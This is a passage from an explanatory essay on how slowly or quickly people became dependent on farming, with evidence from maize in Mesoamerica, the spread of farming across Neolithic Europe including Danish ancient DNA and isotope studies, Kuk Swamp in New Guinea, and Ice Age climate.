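| Substantial maize eating to a maize staple in Belize | 4,700 | 4,000 | 700 |
| Earliest maize in the Tehuacán Valley to settled farming there | 5,400 | 3,250 | 2,150 |

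Smith's 5,500-year figure starts with squash, which people were unlikely to adopt as a staple. The 4,300-year figure starts with maize but includes the time the crop took to reach Belize. Where people already had maize, the measured delays are closer to 2,000 years. The delay in the Balsas valley, where people first domesticated maize, is unknown because no comparable series of skeletons exists there. It could have been longer, since the first farmers there had the least productive plants.

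Belize and Tehuacán may not be typical of the Americas either. UC Santa Barbara's *The Roots of a Staple Crop* quotes Kennett as saying in 2020 that the Belize evidence for maize as a staple was the earliest the team knew of. Two years later, Kennett and colleagues placed the earliest case at Paredones, on the north coast of Peru, where isotopes in teeth suggest that maize became a staple between 6,000 and 5,000 years ago.

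Isotopes also show only when people came to depend on maize, not on crops in general. Manioc, squash and chili peppers have much the same carbon values as wild forest plants, so a family that got half its calories from manioc would look like foragers in the isotope record. Starch on stone tools suggests that people near the Belize shelters were processing manioc and chilies as well as maize, possibly by 6,500 years ago. The rise after 4,700 years ago could therefore partly reflect farmers replacing other crops with maize.

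Climate might explain why people waited, but the evidence from Tehuacán is thin. Somerville and colleagues reconstructed past conditions there from isotopes in deer and rabbit bones, but they had only one rabbit bone from the 1,300 years just before settled farming. They found that maize cultivation began in a fairly wet period and that farming intensified much later, possibly as the climate shifted between dry and wet.

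### Low-level food production

Smith calls the economies in this long interval "low-level food production". The term covers societies that produce some of their food but get less than about 30 to 50% of their yearly calories from domesticated plants and animals. Some have no domesticated species. The Owens Valley Paiute of eastern California, for instance, built dams and ditches up to four miles long to water wild root plants, which they did not sow or weed.

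The archaeologist Richard MacNeish used an older label, "incipient agriculture", for the Mexican societies of the millennia before farming villages. Smith objects that the term implies people were heading towards something they could not have foreseen. Low-level food producers lasted longer in Mexico than the full-time farmers who followed them, and elsewhere many such societies never became farmers. The Nuaulu of the Indonesian island of Seram got about 40% of their calories from wild species, 30% from domesticated crops and 30% from tended groves of sago palm. The anthropologist Roy Ellen thought they could have managed without the crops fairly easily and had some incentive not to expand their gardens.

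These examples show that a mixed economy can last, but a long-lasting economy isn't necessarily stable. If crops gained one percentage point of the diet per century, a society would remain a low-level food producer for several thousand years while steadily becoming a farming one. Smith allows for some change, describing the Mexican economies as "essentially stable, if gradually changing". Distinguishing stability from steady change requires measurements of diet from within the interval. In Belize, these suggest that people ate little maize for a long time before a fairly rapid rise, which supports Smith, at least for maize.

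But the plant was changing in the meantime. Each generation could have eaten much as its parents did while saving seed that made the cobs slightly bigger, until maize yielded enough to be worth growing on a large scale. A stable way of life is therefore compatible with a slow preparation for farming. The anthropologist Winterhalder also points to social and economic reasons, and he and Kennett listed seven that could have kept mixed economies going.

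Dependence on maize could also decline. *Stable isotope evidence for pre-colonial maize agriculture and animal management in the Bolivian Amazon* reports that in the eighth century AD people of the Casarabe culture ate about as much maize as the Maya did, but that they ate less from around AD 800. They may have grown a wider range of crops or traded for more of their food, so this was not necessarily a return to foraging. The decline is still evidence against the idea that people with a productive grain could only become more dependent on it.

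### Native crops in eastern North America

People in the forests of the eastern United States domesticated at least four local seed plants by about 3000 BC: a squash, sunflower, marsh elder and a goosefoot related to quinoa. Smith dates the region's first farming economies to between AD 900 and 1100, about 4,000 years later. Those economies depended on maize, which came from Mexico, so the 4,000 years do not measure how long any native plant took to become a staple.

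The delay was shorter for maize itself. Smith includes it among the crops of the Hopewell societies, which would mean that people were growing it by AD 200, at least 700 years before they relied on it. That date is somewhat uncertain, since elsewhere in the same article he calls Hopewell farmers "premaize". Carbon isotopes in human bone from southern Ontario to northern Florida then shifted towards a maize diet within about two centuries. Smith cautions that the isotopes can't be converted directly into shares of calories, but the change appears faster than the one in Belize, and it covered a much larger area.

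How much people depended on the native crops before AD 900 is still uncertain. Smith thinks some groups used them considerably more from about 350 BC. Ancient human faeces from Mammoth Cave in Kentucky are full of their seeds, which may indicate heavy use even earlier but could equally be from snacks that cavers took with them. Bone isotopes are little help, because the native seed crops have carbon values like those of the wild plants around them. If some communities were getting half their food from these crops, farming in eastern North America began well before AD 900, and the rapid change visible in the bones was partly a switch from one set of crops to another.

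## The arrival of farming in Europe

Europe has the best evidence for abrupt change because its first farmers brought crops and animals that people in Southwest Asia had spent millennia domesticating. In Denmark, migrants replaced most of the foragers within about two centuries, starting around 3950 BC. But farmers had lived in Greece for about 3,000 years before any settled in Denmark, and the farming frontier barely moved for more than half of that time.

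### A slow front with fast stretches

In the early 1970s the archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza compared the earliest dates for farming at sites across Europe with each site's distance from Southwest Asia. They estimated that farming had spread at about 1 km a year. In 2005 Ron Pinhasi, Joaquim Fort and Ammerman repeated the analysis with 735 sites and found a rate of between 0.6 and 1.3 km a year.

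Farmers rarely advanced at that average speed. They reached Europe around 7000 BC, but hardly moved beyond Greece between about 6600 and 6000 BC, according to idw's *Cold without consequences* (2026), a press release on the German science news service. Some then spread along the Mediterranean coast as far as Portugal within about 500 years. Others went overland, building villages in the Carpathian Basin, around modern Hungary, by about 7,500 years ago and reaching the Rhine by about 7,300 years ago, according to Spinney's *When the First Farmers Arrived in Europe, Inequality Evolved*. Further north, farmers then took more than a thousand years to enter Denmark.

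The speeds below use rough straight-line distances, so they are a little too low for people who followed coasts and rivers.

| Stretch | Years BC | Distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt in Greece | 6600–6000 | Almost none | Near zero |
| Greece to Portugal by the coast | 6000–5500 | 2,500 km | 5 km a year |
| Carpathian Basin to the Rhine | 5500–5300 | 800 km | 4 km a year |
| Rhine to Denmark | 5300–3950 | 650 km | 0.5 km a year |
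| Greece to Denmark overall | 7000–3950 | 2,000 km | 0.7 km a year |

The coastal advance may have been faster still in places. Anthropology & Primatology's *Spread of Farming in Europe* (2026) cites an estimate of over 400 km per generation, or about 16 km a year. At that pace farmers would have reached southern Spain from Greece in about 150 years, but the dates suggest the journey took about 400. The estimate therefore probably describes the fastest part of the journey. The archaeologist Detlef Gronenborn told Spinney that farmers also made "stepwise movements with sometimes hundreds of kilometers covered" over land, and that people later settled the areas in between.

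Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza explained the average speed with a model called the wave of advance. Farmers have more children than the land nearby can support, some of the children settle a short distance away, and their children do the same. If the population grows at rate *r* and people move in random directions, the front advances at 2√(*rD*). Here *D* is the average squared distance between the homes of parents and children, divided by four times the length of a generation. Suppose the population grows by 3% a year, a generation is 25 years, and children settle about 30 km from their parents. Then *D* is 9 square kilometres a year and the front advances at about 1 km a year.

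That front takes 2,500 years to cover 2,500 km, but it passes through any one valley much faster. The calculation is the same as for the spread of tough ears through a field of wheat. For farmers to go from 10% to 90% of the number the valley can support, the ratio of occupied to free land has to rise 81-fold. This takes about 150 years, or six generations, at 3% a year, and about 440 years at 1%. Few farming populations have grown by 3% a year for long, so the quickest local changes in Europe probably required a large initial group of settlers, or foragers who joined them.

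With the faster growth rate, the belt of land that farmers are still filling is only about 150 km deep. Nearly everyone outside it lives in a region that has only foragers or is already full of farmers. Europe's farming population would still rise gradually over two or three thousand years.

### Did cold winters stop the farmers in Greece?

A common explanation for the halt in Greece is that bitter, unpredictable winters made it too risky to found new villages. Anthropology & Primatology lists the climate evidence for this. One model estimates three to five extreme cold events a year between 6600 and 6000 BC. Pollen suggests that during an abrupt cold period late in the halt, winters cooled by 2°C around the Aegean and by more than 4°C in eastern Macedonia. None of these records comes from an archaeological site.

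In November 2026 Niklas Hausmann and Danai Theodoraki published a test of the idea in the journal *PNAS*. They studied 121 limpet shells from Franchthi, a cave and shoreline settlement in southern Greece where people ate limpets and discarded the shells. A limpet's shell grows in layers, and the oxygen isotopes in each layer depend partly on the temperature of the sea. *High-resolution climatic changes at Early Neolithic Franchthi* identifies their method as laser-induced breakdown spectroscopy, in which a laser vaporises tiny spots of shell and the light they give off reveals their chemistry. This showed the seasons of growth, so the team could take isotope samples from the layers that grew in winter. Archäologie Online's *Kälte ohne Folgen* reports that they then compared the temperatures with animal bones from the same layers of the site.

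They found no winter cooling of the proposed size, and no statistically significant link between sea temperature and the animals people ate. Anthropology & Primatology describes the temperature result as the more reliable, but notes that the shells may cover few separate winters. Four of the 17 shells from one layer recorded almost the same temperatures, so some of the limpets may have lived in the same years. A sample of so few winters could easily miss a disaster that came once in twenty years. It would be less likely to miss severe cold that came several times every year, unless each cold spell was too short to chill the sea.

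Franchthi is also on a mild coast. Farmers who went north overland would have entered colder country, where the Macedonian pollen may be a better guide to the climate than limpets from the Peloponnese. The study therefore makes cold a less likely reason for the delay along the coast, but cold could still have delayed farmers inland.

The dates also show that the abrupt cold period known as the 8.2-kiloyear event can't have started the halt, though it could have prolonged it. The cold period lasted from about 6200 to 6000 BC, and by 6200 BC the halt had already gone on for 400 years.

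### New people in Denmark

The long halt in farming's spread south of Denmark ended with migration. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) combines DNA from 100 skeletons covering 7,300 years with isotopes from the bones and teeth, and with pollen from a lake on Zealand, Denmark's largest island.

From about 8500 to 3950 BC the people of Denmark were genetically much alike, even though their tools changed several times. Then people arrived whose ancestry went back largely to farmers in Anatolia, in modern Turkey. These newcomers also had between 10% and 35% forager ancestry, most of it from foragers other than those in Denmark. Allentoft and colleagues estimate that much of the mixing happened before the farmers reached Denmark. Only some of the later farmers had ancestry from Danish foragers. It made up less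 than about 10% of their ancestry and appears mostly after about 3450 BC.

Diet changed at the same time. Seafood raises the levels of both carbon-13 and nitrogen-15 in human bone, and the last Danish foragers got most of their protein from the sea. From the start of the Neolithic, the carbon-13 value was about −20 per mil, which indicates a diet from the land.

The landscape changed less abruptly. Farmers cleared some of the old forest, but birch and hazel replaced it, and the amount of open land barely changed at first. Heavy clearance began only around 3700 BC, about 250 years after the first farmers came, and the forest returned within another two centuries.

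Allentoft and colleagues conclude that foragers persisted for decades and perhaps centuries after farmers arrived. The earliest person in their study with typical farmer ancestry, a woman from a bog at Viksø, lived between 3946 and 3768 BC. Several people with forager ancestry have dates that overlap with hers, including one whose DNA survived in a piece of chewed birch pitch from about 3900 to 3700 BC. In *Skelett vittnar om jordbrukets intåg i Skandinavien* (Delaryd 2026), Karl-Göran Sjögren, an archaeologist who worked on the study, estimates that the whole change in southern Scandinavia took a couple of hundred years. The skeletons come mostly from eastern Denmark, where bone survives well, so the change may have happened differently in the west.

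Food remains give some reason to doubt that diets changed suddenly. *Marine exploitation and the arrival of farming* (2025) finds that shell heaps, fishing gear and traces of aquatic food in pots continue well into the Neolithic, and that coastal fishing may even have intensified. Archaeology News Report's *Prehistoric Danish people continued to eat fish and hunt* (2026) describes animal remains from the southern Danish island of Lolland that also indicate fishing and hunting after farming arrived.

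*Marine exploitation and the arrival of farming* uses a population model to suggest how the two kinds of evidence could fit together. If some families keep fishing while farming families have slightly more surviving children, most of the dead will eventually be farmers. The average skeleton will then have the chemistry of a land diet, even though no fishing family has changed what it eats. If the number of farmers grew 1% a year faster than the number of fishers, an evenly mixed population would have nine farmers for every fisher after about 220 years. Part of the abrupt shift in the bones could therefore come from farmers becoming a larger share of Denmark's population, rather than from people changing their diets.

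### Rødhals Man

A tooth from one Danish forager shows that he changed his diet, and roughly when. Local residents found his skeleton in 1956 in a shell heap at Rødhals, on the small island of Sejerø, 18 km from Zealand. Anders Fischer, John Meadows and colleagues published a new analysis of the skeleton in *Antiquity* in November 2026.

Carbon in the sea has an older radiocarbon age than carbon in the air, so the bones of people who live on seafood appear too old. Anthropology & Primatology's *Rødhals Man* (2026) explains that the team used an estimate of the man's diet to correct five radiocarbon dates, and put his death most likely between 3890 and 3770 BC. Without such corrections, the last foragers would seem to have died out earlier than they did, and the boundary between foragers and farmers would look sharper than it was.

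The researchers cut the root of a premolar into thin slices to follow his diet through childhood. A tooth root forms gradually, and its dentine keeps the chemistry of the food a child ate at the time, whereas bone renews itself throughout life. The slices covered the period from about age seven to his early teens. The team used carbon, nitrogen and sulphur isotopes to estimate how much of his protein came from shallow eelgrass meadows, deeper water and land.

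As a child he ate mainly food from the eelgrass meadows, such as shellfish, flatfish and eel. The values move sharply towards land food between the slices for ages 12 and 13, and his thigh bone has a similar mix, so he kept the new diet as an adult. He still got most of his protein from the sea, but he ate more land food than was usual for coastal people among the 65 other Danish foragers in the comparison.

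*This Prehistoric Hunter-Gatherer Witnessed the First Farmers* (Lee, 2026) reports that the hunter-gatherer was between 30 and 40 when he died. His diet therefore changed between roughly 3920 and 3790 BC, within about 160 years of the first farmers' arrival in Denmark.

Isotopes can't distinguish farmed beef from hunted venison. *6,000-year-old hunter-gatherer met Denmark's first farmers* (Ancient Herald, 2026) gives the team's two main reasons for thinking the man's land food came from farms. Foragers who lived inland usually ate freshwater fish, and he did not. His grave also resembles those of the first farmers more than those of late foragers. The grave is decent evidence of contact with farmers, but people can copy farmers' burial customs without eating their food.

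Hunting could also explain why his diet changed at 12 or 13, since a boy of that age might have begun joining adults on trips to Zealand. But adults from other coastal camps presumably hunted too, and their bones do not usually show as much land food. Farm food seems the more likely explanation, but it is far from certain.

If the explanation is right, a forager could add farm food to his diet within a year or two while keeping most of his old way of life. Maize took 700 years to become a staple in Belize, but that was a much larger change. We cannot tell from his life how common such changes were or whether they lasted. Fischer conceded that "it is only one person's story, and only one generation".

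### Migrants and converts

Migration and adoption can both change a place quickly, but for different reasons. Migrants bring seed, breeding animals and the skills to use them, so the pace of local change depends on how many settlers come and how fast they multiply. Foragers who adopt farming have to obtain the seed and animals and learn to manage them, which a household could do in a few years. But they can also take only the parts of farming that suit them, so adoption may be complete within one lifetime or still incomplete after 2,000 years.

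To distinguish the two, researchers need to know a person's ancestry and diet. Several of the Scandinavian skeletons are from people of forager ancestry who lived after farming arrived, and their diets differed a good deal.

| Person | Approximate date (BC) | Ancestry | Diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragsholm Man, Denmark | 4000–3710 | Local forager | Typical of farmers |
| Rødhals Man, Denmark | 3890–3770 | Local forager | Mostly seafood, with more land food from his early teens |
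| Man from Evensås, western Sweden | 3960–3780 | Forager | Mostly seafood |
| Vittrup Man, Denmark | 3200 | Forager, related to people in Norway and Sweden | Seafood in childhood, farm food as an adult |

Dragsholm Man is the best example of full adoption. Allentoft and colleagues found no farmer ancestry in him, but he ate as farmers did and his grave held farmers' goods. The Evensås man and a teenager found at the same site seem to have kept the old diet. Delaryd quotes Sjögren as saying that some local people seem to have adapted, while others withdrew and tried to keep their traditional life, which proved unsustainable in the long run.

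Vittrup Man's diet changed more completely than Rødhals Man's, probably because he moved from a foraging society to a farming one. *Vittrup Man* (Fischer, Sjögren and colleagues, 2024) reports traces of seal, whale, sea fish, and sheep or goat in the hardened deposits on his teeth, and dates the move to his late teens. By then, farmers had lived in Denmark for about 700 years. His life shows how quickly a person could join a farming society, but he did not live through a society's change from foraging to farming.

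Archaeologists still disagree about who started farming in Sweden. *Crops, Cattle and Human DNA*, by Gruber, Carlsson and Gill, attributes the change in Östergötland, in the south, to local foragers who took up farming. It argues that the sites support local adoption and that the available DNA does not contradict it. Allentoft and colleagues, however, detected no mixture with local foragers in early farmers from Sweden. If local people had taken up farming in large numbers, some of their ancestry should appear in later farmers. A small group of foragers who took up farming but left few descendants could have gone undetected, so local people may still have planted the first fields in Östergötland, even if migrants' descendants soon took over.

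### Britain

Farming reached Britain at about the same time as Denmark, around a thousand years after it had reached the nearest parts of the continent. In *Gathering Time* (2011), Alasdair Whittle, Frances Healy and Alex Bayliss combined many radiocarbon dates in a statistical model. They concluded that farming in Britain began in the south-east of England in the century before 4000 BC. It spread slowly for about two centuries and then much faster, reaching most of Britain and Ireland by around 3700 BC.

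Farming also reached Britain mainly through migration. In *Ancient genomes indicate population replacement in Early Neolithic Britain* (2019), Selina Brace, Yoan Diekmann and colleagues compared 67 Neolithic people with six earlier foragers. They found overwhelming support for the view that farmers from the continent introduced agriculture, and only small local contributions from foragers. In several other parts of Europe, forager ancestry increased again later in the Neolithic as the two populations mixed, but Brace and colleagues saw no such increase in Britain. Six foragers are a small sample, but they were genetically similar to foragers elsewhere in western Europe, so more skeletons would probably not change the main result.

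Crops arrived quickly in Britain, but Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller argue in *Did Neolithic farming fail?* (2012) that cereal growing declined after about 3300 BC and that people lived mainly by herding until about 1500 BC. Their evidence is radiocarbon dates for cereal grains and for gathered foods such as hazelnuts. They also link the decline to a worsening climate and a fall in population.

Grain and nutshell reach the fire in different ways, which weakens this evidence. People throw nutshells away, often into a hearth, but they try not to burn grain, so a change in cooking or rubbish disposal could look like a change in farming. Rosie Bishop replied in 2015 that people in Scotland continued to grow cereals through the Late Neolithic, particularly in the north. Stevens and Fuller may therefore be right about much of southern Britain while overstating the decline across the whole island.

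Even on their account, people did not return to living entirely by foraging. They kept cattle and other livestock, which is a form of farming. But for perhaps 1,800 years, many relied less on crops than their ancestors had.

### Where foragers held on

Maps of the farming frontier can also make the switch to farming look quicker than it was. They usually mark the earliest farming in each area, but foragers may have lived nearby long after that date. In the lowlands around the Rhine and Meuse, they remained for more than 2,000 years.

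Farmers settled the region's loess, a fertile soil of windblown dust, from about 5300 BC. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* reports that people in the Dutch wetlands and along the Meuse kept a high share of forager ancestry until well after 3000 BC. They lived on a mix of farmed and wild food, and often had closer ties with people along the same waterway than with farmers who lived nearer. Women from farming communities joined them and probably brought new skills, but the two groups kept distinct cultures. The wetlands were probably good for fishing and poor for growing wheat, which would have given the people there less reason to switch to farming.

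Some foragers took up parts of farming fairly early. *New evidence on the earliest domesticated animals and possible small-scale husbandry* describes domesticated animals in the lower Scheldt valley, in modern Belgium, from about 4800 to 4600 BC. Foragers there may have bred the animals themselves rather than just trading for them, which would have required long contact with experienced herders. They also adopted new ways of working flint and began making pottery around the same time. Even so, the first farm animals appeared 500 to 700 years after farmers had settled the loess, and people in the region's wetlands were still combining farming with foraging more than 1,600 years later.

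In Spain and Portugal too, farmers spread quickly along the coast, but some people inland kept foraging. *The maternal genetic make-up of the Iberian Peninsula* dates the start of the transition there to about 5700 BC and says that foragers and farmers coexisted for as long as two millennia. The transition looks abrupt if measured by the earliest farms, which spread along the Mediterranean coast within a few generations, but much slower if measured by the last foragers.

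The first farming migrants did not reach the eastern Baltic. Zvelebil, who proposed the thresholds for dependence on farming, thought that foragers there adopted farming piecemeal over many centuries. Ancient DNA supports part of his account. *The Neolithic Transition in the Baltic Was Not Driven by Admixture with Early European Farmers* (Jones et al., 2017) reports on six people who lived there between about 8,300 and 4,800 years ago. Forager ancestry persisted into the Neolithic, and the newcomers who arrived later came from the north and from the steppe north of the Black Sea, not from Anatolia. Some of those migrants could have brought livestock, so the absence of Anatolian ancestry does not prove that local people took up farming on their own.

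*Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* finds even longer continuity around the lower Dnipro in Ukraine, where the same population lived for over 4,000 years, from before the Neolithic until its end. Almost everywhere else in Europe, population turnover drove the change. Archaeologists in eastern Europe often use "Neolithic" for the period when people began making pottery, whether or not they farmed, so the people along the Dnipro may have been foragers for much of those 4,000 years. This makes the Ukrainian case weaker evidence for slow local adoption of farming than it first appears.

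## How many times farming began, and how close together

People probably began farming independently in at least seven parts of the world, and the number may be over twenty. Europe is not one of them, because its first farmers lived on crops and animals from Southwest Asia. All the well-supported starts fall within the last 12,000 years, which makes a shared cause likely. But they span nearly 7,000 years, so the cause did not act everywhere at once.

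### How archaeologists count origins

The Russian agronomist Nikolai Vavilov, who died in 1943, looked for each crop's origin where the crop was most varied. This led him to think that people in the highlands of Ethiopia and its neighbours might have independently domesticated emmer, barley, oats and lentils. *Unravelling domestication* notes that later work disproved this. People in the Ethiopian highlands do seem to have domesticated other plants, including coffee, finger millet and a tiny-grained cereal called t'ef.

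*Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2001) uses two tests of whether a region began farming independently. Its first crops should be distinctive, with no early trace of crops from other centres, and its people should have had no farming neighbours when they started. Eastern North America passes both tests, because people there grew native crops long before maize arrived from Mexico.

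The tests detect borrowed seeds better than borrowed ideas. Someone who had heard of people planting their food could have tried it with local plants, and archaeologists would find only the local plants. Such borrowing is very unlikely between China and Mexico, but much harder to rule out between China's rice growers and millet growers.

Some cases are only partly independent. Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2014) report in *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication* that the first people to grow pearl millet in the West African Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, already kept domesticated animals. So did the first crop growers in southern India. The crops were local, but the people who first grew them had not gone straight from foraging to growing crops.

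In 2001, Richerson and colleagues counted about ten origins of farming and thought the list was unlikely to double. In 2014, Fuller and colleagues put the number at "perhaps more than 20". Archaeologists had studied more regions and plants by then, but the total also depends on how finely researchers divide regions. The 2001 list has a single centre for sub-Saharan Africa, for instance, while Fuller and colleagues discuss pearl millet in the west and sorghum in the east as separate cases.

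The table covers nine regions, with dates in years ago. A question mark means the date is disputed or the evidence for it is indirect. The dates for Africa and India, and several others, come from Fuller and colleagues.

| Region and early crops | First cultivation | First domesticated crop | Dependence on farming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest Asia: wheat, barley | 11,700? | 10,500 | 9,300? |
| North-western South America: squash | 11,000? | 11,000? | 6,000–5,000? |
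| Mexico: squash, maize | 10,000? | 10,000 | 4,500 |
| Northern China: millets | 10,000–8,000? | 8,000–6,300? | 7,900 in a few villages, 6,000 more widely |
| Yangtze valley: rice | 13,000–8,000? | 7,000–5,500 | After 6,600? |
| Highland New Guinea: taro, banana, yam | 10,000?, or 6,950–6,440 | Unknown | 5,000–3,500? |
| West Africa: pearl millet | 6,000–5,000? | Before 4,000 | Unknown |
| Eastern North America: squash, sunflower | 5,000 | 5,000–4,000 | 2,000–900? |
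| India: millets, mung bean | Unknown | Before 4,500 | Before 3,500? |

People usually took two thousand years or more to go from first cultivating plants to depending on them, though a few millet villages in northern China may have been much quicker. Farmers also took a long time to transform the land. In northern China, forests began to shrink about 5,000 years ago, millennia after domesticated millet had become widespread. In Peru's Ñanchoc Valley, people were eating a range of crops by 8,000 years ago, but the first signs of irrigation ditches date from some 2,000 years later.

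### Kuk Swamp

Highland New Guinea was one of two centres that Richerson and colleagues listed as controversial. Most of the evidence comes from Kuk Swamp in the Wahgi Valley, where the archaeologist Jack Golson and his colleagues worked for much of the 1970s. Modern plantation drains had cut through the remains of much older gardens. Over the years the excavators dug more than 200 trenches and recorded about 10 km of drain wall.

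*Origins of agriculture at Kuk Swamp in the Highlands of New Guinea* (Denham, Haberle and colleagues, 2003) dates the first three phases of activity at the swamp. People used the swamp's edge about 10,220 to 9,910 years ago. They were planting on mounds by 6,950 to 6,440 years ago and digging ditches by 4,350 to 3,980 years ago.

The remains from the first phase are a water channel and an adjacent patch of ground with pits, shallow runnels and stakeholes. *Phase 1*, a chapter on these finds by Denham, Golson and Hughes, describes a stone flake with taro starch on its edge and a pestle used to prepare yam. Taro, a starchy root crop, grows well in wet ground, so people may have planted it in the runnels. The stakes could have held up bananas or edible cane grass, as they do in local gardens today.

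The three disagree about whether this was farming. Golson and Hughes think people dug the channel to drain the swamp's edge for planting. They point out that parts of it ran straight and that it seemed to cut through raised ground, which a stream would normally go around.

Denham (2004), in *Early Agriculture in the Highlands of New Guinea*, replotted the channel's course and found that it wandered slightly where the recorded points were close together. It was straight only where the points were far apart and someone had joined them with a line. The ground it crossed rose by less than 20 cm, and much of that rise may have formed later, as the peatier soil around it dried and shrank. Denham concluded that the channel was probably natural and that some of the pits might be too. This weakened the case that the pits were a garden, which had rested mainly on the supposed drain next to them.

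Later work on the soil and plant remains strengthened the case again. The 2017 chapter describes the surface as consistent with a cleared and planted plot, though Denham still thinks the evidence falls short of showing agriculture. That caution seems right. The stakeholes and tools show that people were there, and the starch shows that they processed taro and yam, but people can gather both plants wild.

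Archaeologists have found no sign that people used the swamp's edge during the next 3,000 years. Charcoal and pollen indicate that people kept burning the surrounding forest. The excavators attribute this to shifting cultivation, in which farmers clear a plot, plant it for a few seasons and move on. Foragers burn vegetation too, but farming is a reasonable guess because the forest at Kuk kept shrinking over a long period.

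The evidence from the second phase is much better. People dug regular networks of hollows and heaped the soil on the ground between them. The hollows stayed damp enough for taro, while bananas, yams and sugarcane could grow on the drier mounds. The clay at Kuk lacks the properties that make some clay soils form similar patterns naturally. Some of the hollows contain so many banana phytoliths that bananas must have been growing in the plots. At about the same time, grassland kept open by fire replaced much of the forest on the valley floor. *Ten Thousand Years of Cultivation at Kuk Swamp*, a 2017 book edited by Golson, Denham and three colleagues, calls these mounds "the earliest unequivocal evidence of agriculture" in the highlands.

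By the third phase people were digging networks of ditches, some meeting at right angles. Fuller and colleagues think highlanders came to depend on farming between 5,000 and 3,500 years ago, judging by ditched fields, wooden spades and probable permanent settlements. *Emergence of a Neolithic in highland New Guinea by 5000 to 4000 years ago* describes stone carving, shaped pestles and ground axes from Waim, another highland site. These finds date from 5,050 to 4,200 years ago, about 1,000 years before Neolithic migrants arrived from Southeast Asia, so those migrants can't have introduced farming.

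Highlanders took between 1,400 and 3,500 years to become dependent on cultivation if it began with the mounds, and at least 5,000 years if it began in the first phase.

### Crops grown from cuttings

Part of the uncertainty at Kuk comes from how people grow these crops. To grow more taro, yams or bananas, a farmer replants a piece of an old plant, and the new plant is a genetic copy. *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants* explains that the changes archaeologists track in cereals, such as the loss of shattering and larger seeds, aren't important in these crops. Many bananas have instead lost almost all their seeds.

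Larger tubers are not a reliable sign of domestication either. A yam replanted in loosened soil grows bigger without any genetic change, just as barley at el-Hemmeh grew plumper with more water. Fuller and colleagues conclude that people could have cultivated some tubers for a long time without domesticating them. Tubers also preserve badly, so archaeologists mostly rely on starch grains and phytoliths, which seldom show whether anyone planted the crop.

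Crops grown from cuttings could have changed very quickly. Someone who found a yam with an unusually smooth or mild tuber could copy that plant straight away, without waiting for its genes to spread through a field. But farmers also adopt wild seedlings that come up by themselves, which brings new variation into the crop. Fuller and colleagues say that nobody can yet estimate how fast any crop grown this way was domesticated. The slow rates for wheat, barley and rice may therefore be a poor guide to much of the tropics.

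At Kuk, archaeologists have dated the gardens rather than the crops. Wet sediment buried and protected the plots at the swamp's edge, but erosion and later farming have probably destroyed any early gardens on the slopes above. Cultivation in the valley had begun by the time people built the mounds, and it could have begun much earlier.

### A shared trigger?

People in Southwest Asia were probably cultivating cereals by 11,700 years ago. People in eastern North America began growing crops about 5,000 years ago, a thousand years after farmers reached Britain. By these dates, the world's change to farming was slow, but both starts fall within the last 4% of our species' existence.

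A rough calculation suggests that this is not a coincidence. It excludes the Americas, because people arrived there late and could not have farmed there much earlier, which leaves six regions in the table. If each region was equally likely to start farming at any time in the last 50,000 years, when people had abilities much like ours, the chance that all six started in the last 12,000 years is 0.24 to the sixth power, or about 1 in 5,000. If only three of the six started independently, the chance is about 1 in 70.

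The real odds are less extreme, because more people were alive in later millennia to try farming and traces of earlier attempts are more likely to have disappeared. Even so, a shared cause is a better explanation than chance, and the best candidate is the end of the Ice Age.

### Was the Ice Age too unstable for farming?

Richerson and colleagues argue that farming was impossible during the last Ice Age and, in the long run, "compulsory" after it. Their main evidence for the first claim is Greenland ice, whose layers record temperature and dust. The climate swung sharply during the Ice Age, over periods from a decade to a thousand years, but has been far steadier for the last 11,600 years. Sediments off California show a similar contrast, with water temperature varying by about 8°C during much of the Ice Age and about 2°C since.

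Large areas were also drier, and the air held less carbon dioxide, about 190 parts per million compared with 250 at the start of the present warm period. Plants therefore grew less and lost more water for each unit of growth.

Weather still destroys roughly a tenth of a typical country's crops. If Ice Age weather was as unstable at lower latitudes as in Greenland, droughts and floods that now come once a century might have come once a decade. Foragers could eat whichever plants did well that year, but farmers who relied on one or two species would have gone hungry. Even in a fast case, people in what is now Iraq needed about 4,000 years to go from fairly unspecialised foraging to village farming. In the Ice Age, longer climate swings would have changed the local vegetation several times in that time.

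The second claim is that competition would tend to spread farming once it was possible anywhere. Farmers get more food from an area of land than foragers do, so they become more numerous and can buy, persuade or force their neighbours off the land.

Richerson and colleagues also use a simple population model to argue against an older explanation, that people turned to farming because the world slowly filled up. In the model, a population that grows by 1% a year when land is plentiful, and more slowly as the land fills, goes from 1% to 99% of what the land can support in about 920 years. People with modern abilities had lived through some 30,000 years of the Ice Age, so if crowding were enough to cause farming, farming should have begun much earlier.

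They see the Younger Dryas, near the end of the Ice Age, as some support for the importance of instability. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout this period, yet the Natufians in the Levant went back to a more mobile life of hunting and gathering. This suggests that low carbon dioxide was not the only obstacle. But the Younger Dryas was also cold and dry, so it can't show that instability was what mattered.

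An earlier warm period, which began about 130,000 years ago, is harder for the theory to explain. Carbon dioxide stayed high for around 20,000 years, but nobody farmed. Richerson and colleagues reply that people then did not yet behave like modern humans, and that the climate may have been less stable than today's. If they are right about behavior, a good climate was not enough by itself, and people with modern abilities have lived through only one long stable period, which leaves no second case for testing the theory.

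The evidence is also weaker for the tropics. Richerson and colleagues cite signs of variable rainfall there, but their estimate of crop losses assumes that variability increased about as much at low latitudes as in Greenland. Many records from the Southern Hemisphere do not show the Younger Dryas. New Guinea's highlands may have had a steadier climate than the Levant, although carbon dioxide was scarce worldwide.

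Claims of very early cultivation weaken the argument that the ice-age climate made farming impossible, but less than they might seem to. If people sowed cereals at Ohalo II 23,000 years ago, "impossible" is too strong, but they did not go on to depend on farming. The proposed start of rice cultivation 13,000 years ago falls in a warm spell just before the Younger Dryas. Hillman's claim that people at Abu Hureyra planted rye because the climate was getting worse would be a bigger problem, but it depends on three grains.

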